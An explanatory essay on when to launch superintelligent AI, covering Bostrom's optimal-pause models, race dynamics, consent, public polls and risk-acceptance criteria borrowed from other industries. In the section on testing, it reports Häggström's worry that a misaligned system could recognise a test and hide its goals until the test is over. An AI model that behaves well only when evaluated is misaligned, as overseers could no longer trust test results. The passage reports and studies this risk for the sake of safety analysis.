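Bostrom thinks safety research will go fastest just after developers build a superintelligent system but before they release it widely. Researchers could then study the real system instead of guessing what it will be like. They could also raise its abilities gradually and use its help. They would soon solve the easiest problems, and progress would slow again.

In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away and the risk starts at 50%. The risk falls by 10% a year until the system exists, when it is 30%. It then falls at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, to 21%, and by a quarter over the following year, to 15%. After that, it falls by 10% a year again. The best plan is to launch when the risk reaches 15%, after a pause of 1.3 years. The best pause would be 3.6 months if the risk had started at 20%, and three years if it had started at 80%.

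Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then pause before using it fully. If they could build it immediately in this scenario, the best plan would be to do so and then pause for about four years. They would launch two years earlier than under the slower plan, but the risk would be about 19% instead of 15%. Hurrying is better in this case only because people get the benefits sooner.

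The burst of progress is an assumption, as are the rates of 70% and 25%, which nobody has measured. Researchers could plausibly learn more from a finished superintelligent system than from a weaker one. But such a system is also the most dangerous to experiment on, and a company that owns one has the strongest financial reasons to cut the pause short.

### Tests that can change the decision

A pause also gives people time to find out how dangerous the system is. In Bostrom's model of testing, nobody knows the initial risk, which is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another 20%. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

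As a simpler example, suppose a system is equally likely to have a risk of 5% or 80%, an average of 42.5%. If it passes such a test, the lower figure becomes much more likely and the average falls to 18%. If it fails, the average rises to 76%. A company willing to launch at a risk of up to 30% would wait without the test, but could launch after a pass. The test is worthless to a company willing to launch at up to 80%, because it would launch whatever the result.

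These tests are good at exposing terrible systems but don't distinguish well between moderate risks. If a system's risk were equally likely to be 10% or 20%, a pass would raise the probability that it is 10% only from 50% to 53%.

In a scenario where the system is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, where the system already exists, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Some systems pass early, and launching those sooner is worth slightly more risk overall. Because good results lead to an early launch and bad results to a late one, Bostrom concludes that people should choose a rule for responding to evidence rather than a launch date.

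The model assumes that a dangerous system cannot disguise itself, which the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström doubts. In *Full speed ahead!*, he warns that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would probably understand its situation well enough to hide those goals, and he sees early signs of such awareness in present systems. If a system could recognise a test and behave well until it was over, passing would be almost no evidence that it was safe.

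### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Bostrom treats the launch as a single event, but people can also adopt a technology gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how fast an economy should adopt a technology that raises productivity but may be open to serious misuse. Society learns about the danger over time, and industries that have come to depend on the technology may not be able to give it up. The economists find that adoption should usually be slow at first and faster later.

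Suppose there is a 50% chance that a technology is dangerous and, if it is, a 20% chance each year of the danger becoming apparent. After five years with no sign of danger, the probability that the technology is dangerous falls to 25%, and after ten years to 10%. An industry that waits can adopt the technology with more confidence, and is not exposed if the danger appears in the meantime, as it would be if it had adopted the technology in the first year.

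Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster improvement in a technology is a reason to adopt it more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. A more powerful technology does more harm if it proves dangerous, so it is more important to find out whether it is dangerous before depending on it. Companies left to themselves will not adopt it at the best pace if other people bear part of the harm.

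Whether waiting is better depends on how society learns about AI's harms. Gans (2024) points out that if people discover harms mainly by using AI, delay also delays the discovery, and faster adoption may be better. The argument is strongest when people can reverse the decision to adopt. It works well for errors in medical advice or computer code, which users can report and developers can fix, but it fails for extinction, which nobody could learn from. Experience with weaker systems can still help with superintelligence, but only to the extent that both fail in similar ways.

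### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Much of the criticism of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concerns the decision to count only existing people. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, compared it to asking what someone should do if they want to live and don't mind killing others. Bostrom replied that he does not hold this person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view and is worth working out separately. He added that governments behave more as if they cared only about present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

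Habryka's answer is persuasive because even a small concern for humanity's future changes how long it is best to wait. Another commenter reran Bostrom's basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy to make that future safer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the optimal delay rises from 8 months to 11 years. The longer delay lowers life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008 and the risk of extinction at launch from about 19% to 6%.

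The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a different objection, that counting years of life leaves out much of what existing people want. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children, who have time to wait, is roughly balanced by concern for ageing parents, who do not. He thought that AI could help people understand the world, and that the wish for the world to continue belongs in a separate analysis of extinction.

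Moving that wish to a separate analysis is hard to justify, even on a person-affecting view. A woman who hopes her town will still be there in 200 years is an existing person, and extinction would defeat her hope. Concern for parents does not balance that wish either, because people not yet born have no older relatives waiting for a cure.

Many readers took 97% to be a risk that Bostrom finds acceptable. The Brazilian article *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (Exame, 2026) says that by the paper's logic, a technology that destroyed humanity in 96 cases out of 100 would still be mathematically justifiable. Bostrom told a forum critic that the figure is only the risk below which launching would raise life expectancy, and that his simplest model ignores many important factors. He is partly to blame for the misunderstanding, since the figure appears in a table headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

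The same critic noticed a footnote saying that the risk can stand for the share of people who die. Under the formula, a 97% chance of killing everyone is then equivalent to certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would condemn the second option, but the first is worse for anyone who wants humanity to continue, because it would probably leave no survivors. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead, and that the second option would have very unequal results. Both are good reasons to reject that option, but they also show that life expectancy cannot be the only criterion.

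Häggström accuses Bostrom of using memorable phrases that favour speed, such as the comparison with surgery, while remaining free to say that he was only exploring one moral view and recommends no policy. Häggström also complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, and he would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched advanced AI. Bostrom had told Kulveit that a patient makes the final decision about surgery, and that an analysis can inform the choice whoever makes it. That answers the charge that he wants experts to decide, but not the complaint about consent, because no single person can consent on behalf of 8 billion people.

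### Would a pause make AI safer?

In all these models, AI becomes safer as time passes. In reality, safety depends on research, so a pause that only stops development may not reduce the risk. Gan's models are more realistic in this respect, because the delay comes from moving computing power from development to safety research. If researchers need a nearly finished system to make progress, a pause now will achieve less than an equally long pause later.

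Bostrom lists many ways a pause could do harm. Work could move to secret projects or less careful countries, and an exception for national security could shift it to the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving while development stood still, AI could advance suddenly and dangerously when the pause ended. An early pause that seemed pointless could make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. A temporary ban could also become permanent, because each new group of decision-makers might find its own reasons to extend it.

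A commenter on the forum replied that most of these describe a failed pause, not a successful one, which would also restrict chips and algorithms. The commenter argued that governments could control large data centres about as easily as they control nuclear material. This is a fair reply to the claim that a pause is bad in itself. But a government also has to consider how likely a pause is to fail, because a badly enforced one could be worse than none.

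Bostrom's worry about a permanent ban applies mostly to pauses without a clear condition for ending them. The waiting rule has one, a fixed level of risk at which to launch, so the wait will end if the risk keeps falling. The difficulty is measuring the risk well enough to know when it has reached that level.

### Waiting while rivals catch up

If a developer waits, a competitor may launch first. Economists normally expect investors to delay when a project is very uncertain and hard to undo, because waiting gives them more information. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks why the United States and China are instead speeding up their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. Tan's explanation is that the two countries are in a race, and each fears that the other will get there first, so waiting loses its value.

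Suppose a company values its own successful launch at 100 points, a rival's at 40 and a catastrophe at 0. Launching today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and another year of work would halve it. With no rivals, the company should wait, because waiting is worth 90 points and launching now is worth 80. Now suppose a rival will launch during the year with probability q, also at a 20% risk. The rival's launch would be worth 32 points to the company, so waiting is worth 90 − 58q points, which is less than 80 once q is above 17%. If both companies reason this way, both will launch now at a 20% risk, although each would be better off if they both waited.

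The outcome depends on how much worse the company thinks a rival's success would be than its own. If it valued a rival's success at 90 points instead of 40, it would wait unless q was above 56%. Leaders who describe a rival's victory as a disaster therefore make the race more dangerous, even if they are right about the rival.

Self-interest can raise the risk even without a race. Binder points out that a government which fears its own destruction in a nuclear war has more reason to hurry than humanity as a whole. If the government estimates that danger at 1% a year and the risk from AI is falling by 10% a year, then under the waiting rule it should launch when the AI risk falls to about 9%. Humanity, with a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes, should wait until the AI risk falls to about 1%.

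Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading developer uses its lead for extra safety work. It needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the current lead is a few months, and in his scenario the best pause lasts 1.3 years. A pause longer than the lead would need an agreement. He suggests that the United States and China could suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle. In the example of the two companies, such inspections would lower q, and if they brought it below 17%, it would make sense for both to wait.

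## Who may accept the risk on everyone's behalf?

Calculating that a risk is worth taking does not by itself give anyone the right to impose it on other people. Surgeons need a patient's consent even when an operation is plainly in the patient's interest. Nobody has asked most of the 8 billion people who would bear the risk of advanced AI whether they accept it.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI companies to a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it begins to lift. The driver asks his three passengers whether to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing all four of them. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström then considers Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5. Altman could not know the probability of disaster, far more lives were at stake, and he had asked almost nobody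 for permission. Häggström accepts that GPT-5 could do much more good than saving five minutes, but he thinks all three differences gave Altman more reason for restraint than the driver had.

### Can 8 billion people consent?

In medicine, informed consent gives every patient a veto. If everyone on Earth had a veto over large engineering projects, nobody could build a dam or a power grid, and Häggström admits that such a veto would have stopped the technological progress behind today's wealth. He also reports that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks anything weaker than a veto should not be called informed consent, because individuals cannot opt out.

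Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He wrote in 2025 that neither condition was met anywhere. Even a well-informed election would bind only one country. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, and a system they approved could kill the other 96%. Children, who have the most years to lose, cannot vote.

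A majority vote also leaves the minority exposed to a risk they rejected. Democracies accept this for dams and power stations, partly because people who lose the vote can move away, claim compensation or try to reverse the decision later. Extinction would rule out all three, which is a reason to ask for more than a bare majority.

### A ban also imposes risks

Nobody has consented to going without superintelligence either. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes the choice as one between risky paths, because forgoing the technology would also lead to deaths and leave humanity exposed to other existential risks. A woman with incurable cancer never agreed to a ban on a technology that might have cured her. If it were always wrong to expose people to danger without their consent, every policy on AI would be wrong, including a ban.

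But creating a danger is different from leaving one in place. Suppose a dying patient's only hope is an experimental treatment that has a 1% chance of starting a plague in his town. Most people would say he still needs the town's agreement. If his neighbours refuse, the disease kills him, but if he takes the treatment anyway and it starts a plague, he has killed them.

A government that enforces a ban also needs a justification, because it stops willing people from developing something that might save lives. The reply to the consent objection therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks a ban needs no defence, but it does not give a company the right to decide alone. Launching and banning both affect everyone, so the case for public consent applies to both.

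### Who gains and who loses

The same AI can be a good gamble for one person and a bad one for another. Suppose a successful AI would give everyone 20 more years of life, and a failure would kill everyone at once. The table shows the highest risk of failure, rounded, at which launching the AI raises a person's life expectancy.

| Person | Years left without AI | Years left if AI succeeds | Highest risk worth taking |
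|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 60 | 80 | 25% |
| Healthy 50-year-old | 30 | 50 | 40% |
| Healthy 80-year-old | 10 | 30 | 67% |
| Patient with a fatal illness | 1 | 21 | 95% |

These differences almost disappear if success brings everyone the 1,400 years Bostrom assumes, since even the 20-year-old's limit is then 96%. They reverse if the treatment arrives late, because an 80-year-old with ten years left gains nothing from a treatment that takes fifteen years to develop.

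Wealth, unlike age, lowers the risk a person should accept, because rich people gain less from more money. With Jones's welfare function and a relative risk aversion of 2, a person who consumes $200,000 a year should accept at most a 1.4% risk of death to double that amount. The limit is 7.7% at $40,000 and 40% at $10,000, although the 40% figure is too high because the function undervalues poor people's lives.

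An AI can also raise average life expectancy while making most people worse off. Imagine a population of 50-year-olds with 30 years left, and an AI with a 5% risk of killing everyone. If everyone survives, the richest tenth can buy a treatment that adds 20 years. Their remaining life expectancy rises from 30 years to 47.5. For the other 90%, it falls to 28.5, because they face the same risk and get nothing for it. The average across the whole population still rises by 0.4 years.

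A utilitarian adds up the gains and losses, so they would launch this AI if no better option existed. Consent matters to them mainly because of its effects. People usually know their own interests, and a company that does not have to ask them can more easily ignore harm to them.

A contractualist asks whether any individual could reasonably reject the rule others are acting on, and does not let many small gains outweigh one person's serious complaint. In the example, a poor person can object that the rich are risking her life for a treatment she will never receive. Her complaint is especially strong if they could share the treatment, because sharing would turn her loss of 1.5 years into a gain of 17.5. A contractualist would probably make sharing a condition of the launch.

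Contractualism does not always favour caution, though. If everyone will get the treatment, a dying patient may have a stronger complaint against a ban than a healthy person has against a 5% risk. This assumes that contractualists judge a risk by each person's prospects beforehand. If they judge it by what actually happens to people, anyone the AI kills has the stronger complaint, however unlikely her death was. But that standard also seems to forbid cargo flights over cities, since a plane might crash into someone's house.

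### When a few leaders decide

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner warn that the decision will probably fall to a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for existential risk. They observe that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk have all mentioned chances of disaster of about 10% to 25% and continue to develop AI. The paper calls leaving the decision to so few people a "dictatorial" way of combining preferences, because humanity then takes risks that the average person would refuse.

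The leader most willing to accept risk can matter more than the average one. Suppose five companies can each launch a system with a 10% risk of extinction, and the highest risks their leaders would accept are 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 20%. Four refuse, but the fifth launches, and everyone bears the risk. People who find the danger unacceptable are also less likely to found or join such a company.

Money alone is a poor explanation for this willingness. Under Jones's function with a risk aversion of 2, an executive who already consumes $4 million a year should accept a risk of only 0.14% in return for infinite wealth. Such leaders may care less about risk than the function implies, hope for much longer lives, or believe that a rival will launch anyway. Häggström praises Amodei for speaking openly about the dangers, but suspects that glory and ambition drive him more than profit does. Even if Häggström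 is wrong about that, the structural worry remains, because a leader with good motives may still tolerate more risk than the people he exposes to it.

Binder warns in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that spreading better safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because self-interested actors will accept more risk than humanity should. For example, a government that will launch a system only if the risk is below 9% would hold back one with a 15% risk. If researchers give it a technique that cuts the risk to 8%, it launches, and the world faces an 8% risk that it would otherwise have avoided.

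### Do people who may never exist count?

Future generations cannot consent either, and philosophers disagree about whether people who never exist lose anything. On a person-affecting view, extinction is a disaster because it kills 8 billion people and defeats their hopes for the future. On an impersonal view, the loss of every good life that would have followed also counts, and it could be much greater.

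Bostrom took the impersonal view in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), long before his calculations about people alive today. He argued that humanity could one day settle other galaxies, so every year of delay in developing the technology loses an enormous number of possible lives. He still concluded that utilitarians should value safety far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny part of what is available, while extinction loses all of it. By his estimate, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

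If the future would last a billion years and each year is equally valuable, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 10 million years. A ten-year delay loses one part in 100 million of the future's value, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the total risk by more than 0.000001 percentage points.

Other dangers still limit how long a delay is worthwhile, as in Binder's model. If superintelligence would remove a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, a ten-year delay has to lower the extinction risk from AI by at least about one percentage point. On Bostrom's view, a permanent ban could itself count as an existential catastrophe if it kept humanity from ever settling space.

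The person-affecting view avoids these enormous numbers, but a strict version of it gives a government little reason to avoid burying waste that will poison people in 200 years. Any major policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so almost nobody born 200 years from now would have existed under a different policy. Few people accept that implication, which suggests that future people count for something, though not necessarily as much as *Astronomical Waste* requires.

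### Should very large numbers decide?

A one-in-a-million risk of killing all 8 billion people alive today amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. Häggström repeats the calculation with Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10^16 possible future people on Earth and gets an average of 10 billion deaths. The future people outnumber the present ones by more than a million to one, so anyone who gives them all equal weight can almost ignore the interests of everyone now alive.

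Häggström worries mainly about multiplying very small probabilities by very large losses. Blaise Pascal used this kind of reasoning in his 17th-century wager, arguing that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. Crossing a street could in principle start a chain of events that ends in catastrophe, and Häggström puts the chance above 1 in 10^30. Some of Bostrom's estimates, which include people in other galaxies or minds running on computers, are so large that even this probability would mean trillions of expected deaths. Nobody could live by such calculations, and they wouldn't help anyone decide what to do, since staying at home could start a fatal chain of events just as easily.

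Bostrom also calculated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. In a 2016 book, Häggström wrote that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking the calculation literally, which could seem to justify killing millions of people for a reduction in risk too small to measure.

These objections are much weaker when the probability is high. People who think AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction are not relying on a remote possibility, and the risk is serious to them even without counting future generations. For this reason, Häggström now considers arguments about the distant future an impractical detour. The weight given to future generations still affects how long people should wait.

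### Is extinction worse than the same number of separate deaths?

A 10% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of a random 10% of people both mean 800 million expected deaths. Each person has a 10% chance of dying in either case, so someone who cares only about their own survival has no reason to prefer one to the other. A utilitarian who counts only people now alive is also indifferent.

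The gamble's one clear advantage is a 90% chance that nobody dies. The certain loss would leave more than 7 billion people alive, many of them grieving for parents or children. Their descendants could replace the lost population within a few generations, but humanity could not recover from extinction. Anyone who cares about humanity's future therefore has good reason to consider the gamble worse, even if they give future people less weight than people alive today.

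Evolution may also have made people treat the two risks differently. Growiec and Prettner cite Robson and Samuelson (2010), who found that natural selection should favour more aversion to risks that hit a whole population at once than to equal risks that hit individuals separately. Suppose every surviving animal in a population has two offspring per generation. If each animal has its own 10% chance of dying before it breeds, the population grows by about 80% per generation. If instead they all die together with a 10% chance each generation, average growth is the same, but the population has only a 0.5% chance of lasting 50 generations.

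This fits Growiec and Prettner's point that births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. The evolutionary argument explains why people might be more averse to extinction than to separate deaths, but it cannot show that they are right to be. Growiec and Prettner suggest using a higher discount rate in their model to account for this extra aversion. For a one-off risk, this can have the opposite effect, since raising the rate from 2% to 3% slightly increases the risk that their planner accepts.

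Surveys suggest that most people do not see extinction as uniquely bad. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the second and third outcomes differed more in badness than the first and second, but expected most people to disagree, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), an article by one of the researchers who first tested the idea. In a paper with the same title, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Participants wanted to prevent extinction, but most did not consider it uniquely bad compared with a disaster that left a few survivors to recover. More people saw it as uniquely bad when the researchers prompted them to think about the long term, so the usual answer may partly reflect what comes to mind first.

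*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants thought society should spend much more on preventing extinction, but did not rank it above every other problem.

### What risk would the public accept?

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked the public for the highest probability of an AI catastrophe they would accept. Pollsters have instead asked under what conditions companies should build advanced AI, and two American polls covered this in some detail. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, surveyed 2,000 adults for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), and the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

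| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | When to develop superhuman AI | 64% say not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% say as quickly as possible |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | "Slow, heavily regulated" development | 73% in favour |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Holding off on smarter-than-human AI until its developers show that they can control it | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
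| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% choose standards, 21% a ban |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% choose a ban, 17% no regulation |

Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. It is 63% when the alternative is no regulation and 21% when the alternative is safety standards, even though the ban in the second case would end once research proved the systems safe. The 82% result is probably the least reliable, because people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when no drawback is mentioned. The AI Policy Institute also recruited its sample from people who signed up to take surveys online, and both organisations work on AI safety policy.

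None of these answers specifies what level of risk is acceptable. A person who wants AI to be "proven safe" may mean a risk of one in a thousand or one in a billion. If they mean zero risk, no developer is likely to satisfy them, and they are in effect asking for a permanent ban.

The share of voters who are more concerned than excited about AI rises from 41% among those under 35 to 73% among those 65 and over. These answers also do not fit the table of life expectancies, which implies that old people should be the most willing to gamble on a medical revolution. The question covered all the risks of AI, including those to jobs, so it does not measure attitudes to extinction, but the result gives little support to the idea that old people want a faster launch. Häggström expects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of extinction in order to live to 1,000, but he has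 no survey to support this.

Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would let AI development continue if the risk of extinction were below 2%, because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Aaronson calls this limit his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because 35 releases, each with an independent 2% risk, would make extinction more likely than survival. Anyone surveying the public for such a limit would have to specify whether it covered one system, one year or the whole development of AI.

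AI companies could themselves ask the public what level of risk people would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that one developer had done this and gave it a score of 0% on this criterion.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement saying that superintelligence should not be built without public support. Its supporters ranged from Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

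The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would end only when most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and when the project had "strong public buy-in". The first condition concerns whether developers can show that the risk is low, and the second concerns whether people think it is worth taking. Because the statement requires both, experts could not accept the risk on everyone else's behalf, and public support would not be enough without scientific consensus.

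The statement does not say how large a majority counts as "strong", whether the public means one country or the whole world, or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. These gaps probably made it easier for people with very different politics to sign, but a government would have to fill them before enforcing the prohibition. Stuart Russell, who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). But the prohibition would work as a ban until both conditions were met, which might never happen.

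In reply to a proposal for an international treaty against superintelligence, an essay in the magazine Persuasion argues that a ban could block the tools people need to survive. A system that could design a deadly virus might also design a vaccine against all such viruses, and advanced AI might help deflect an asteroid or prevent a collapse of food supplies. The essay argues for government standards and independent testing instead. It also dismisses the idea of runaway superintelligence and claims that AI is much more likely to save humanity than destroy it. Its examples show that AI could reduce some risks, but not that it would reduce more risk than it creates.

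How much people would lose under a ban depends on what they could achieve without superintelligence. The statement's supporters want to keep AI tools for specific problems in medicine and energy. If such tools could produce the vaccines, people would lose little, but if only a superintelligent system could cure the diseases of old age, the loss would be very large.

A rough calculation shows how much a ban would have to reduce the risk of extinction to be worth that loss. About 62 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent one death in ten, about 62 million people who could have been saved would die during a ten-year ban. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.8 percentage points would save about as many people on average, counting only those alive today. If superintelligence could prevent every death, the ban would have to cut the risk by almost 8 points. A person who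 thinks the present risk is 20%, and that ten years of research would halve it, should therefore support the ban in either case. If the present risk is 1%, halving it would not justify the ban in either case unless future generations also counted.

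## How do other dangerous industries decide that a risk is acceptable?

People who live beside a chemical plant have rarely consented to it individually. A regulator decides for them how much danger the plant may put them in. The regulator uses a risk acceptance criterion, a rule set before the assessment that defines which risks a company may take.

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates most workplaces, describes three main criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The first sets a maximum risk for each person, whatever the benefits, on the grounds that everyone has a right to basic protection. The second balances costs and benefits, requiring a safety measure only if it is worth its price. The third requires the best available technology. Each has faults when used alone. Strict limits encourage planning for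 far-fetched worst cases, cost-benefit analysis puts no ceiling on the risk to any one person, and requiring the best technology would force furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicine factory. HSE therefore combines all three.

European transport regulators also require a new system to bring no more risk than the existing ones, as Ziosi and colleagues mention. This comparison works for a new railway, but a superintelligent system would have no predecessor.

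### Britain's limits on the risk to one person

HSE divides risks into three regions, using these yearly chances of death as guidelines:

| Region | Worker | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million |

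In the top region, HSE rules out the activity whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. In the middle region, a company must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and keep it under review. HSE considers a one in a million yearly risk of death extremely small because the average person's yearly chance of dying from any cause is about 1 in 100.

The upper limits rarely decide a case. Even in construction, about 1 worker in 21,000 died on the job in 1999/2000, far below the limit. Public concern can matter more than the numbers. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing adventure activities, although the recorded risk of death was low.

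### The gross disproportion test

The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment about a coal mine, quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*. The owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a safety measure only if that burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A measure is therefore still compulsory when its burden only somewhat outweighs its benefit.

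HSE has no formula for how far a safety measure's cost must exceed its benefit before the disproportion is "gross". As a rule of thumb, its nuclear inspectors started from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant that will run for 25 years and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion each year. The last column gives the number of people multiplied by the value per person, the yearly chance and the 25 years.

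| Harm | People | Value per person (2003) | Expected loss over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

With a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to remove the risk. It would have to install a £60,000 system that did so, even though this is about six times what removing the risk is worth, but it could refuse one that cost £500,000. The official value of preventing a death has since risen to £2,264,000, according to HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*. At that value, preventing the deaths alone is worth £11,320, and the company might have to spend up to about £113,000.

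The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does not consider whether a company can afford a safety measure when deciding whether the duty requires it. A company also cannot use cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk or to avoid established good practice.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that critics call ALARP vague and say it makes companies too cautious and stifles innovation. In November 2025, a British taskforce that wanted "a radical reset" of nuclear regulation made a recommendation relevant to the gross disproportion test, according to *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025). Two days later, the government published guidance that left the legal duties unchanged.

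### Targets for aircraft, reactors and medical devices

The US Federal Aviation Administration sets a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. An airliner that flew 3,000 hours a year at exactly this limit would have a yearly risk of such a failure of about 1 in 330,000.

According to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires operators to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year, and the chance of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. France has a stricter limit for reactor failure, while Britain relies more on keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) and judges each plant separately. Because a limit applies to each reactor, the total risk can still grow as more are built. If 400 reactors all ran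 at the American limit for core damage, there would be one such accident about every 25 years on average.

Behrens and Özcan find that in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk and companies must prove that they meet it. Some agencies base that level on the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving, but Koessler and colleagues find that most appear to copy other industries or countries. Shipping regulators instead use airlines' revenues to estimate how much economic benefit aviation provides for each expected death, and apply the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits, since a scientific discovery can be worth far more to the public than to the company that made it.

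For medical devices, the international standard ISO 14971 sets no numerical limit on risk. The manufacturer sets its own criteria in advance, then reduces each risk, preferring safer design, protective features such as alarms, and warnings and training, in that order. If a remaining risk still fails the criteria and can't practicably be reduced further, the manufacturer may review the evidence on whether the medical benefit of the intended use outweighs it. If it doesn't, the manufacturer must change the device or its intended use, or the risk remains unacceptable. Finally, the manufacturer weighs all the remaining risks together against the benefits.

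Suppose an implanted heart pump causes a stroke in 10% of patients each year, and engineers cannot reduce that risk. The benefit could justify the pump for patients who would otherwise have a 50% chance of dying within a year, but not for people with mild heart disease. In medicine, a large benefit can justify a risk that fails the manufacturer's own criteria, whereas Britain's upper limits normally apply whatever the benefit. The medical rule is easier to defend because the patient who takes the risk also gets the benefit and can refuse the operation.

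### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on each person's risk treats a thousand separate deaths the same as one accident that kills a thousand people. To tell them apart, regulators draw an FN-curve, which shows, for each number of deaths N, the highest acceptable frequency F of accidents that kill at least that many people.

HSE regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site as intolerable if the accident is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from a study of the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, extended the limit to other death tolls, so that an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times less frequent. Under the Dutch limit for nuclear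 accidents, it must be a hundred times less frequent.

| Deaths in one accident | Highest yearly frequency, British curve | Highest yearly frequency, Dutch curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |

The number of deaths multiplied by their frequency is 0.01 at every point on the British curve. On the Dutch curve, this product falls as accidents get larger, so the limit is stricter for one accident that kills 1,000 people than for a hundred accidents that kill ten each. The withdrawn British guidance notes that researchers had questioned this aversion to large accidents. A country that pays more to prevent a death in a large accident than in a small one will save fewer lives with the same money. That objection is weaker for extinction, because for anyone who cares about humanity's future, extinction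 is worse than the same number of separate deaths.

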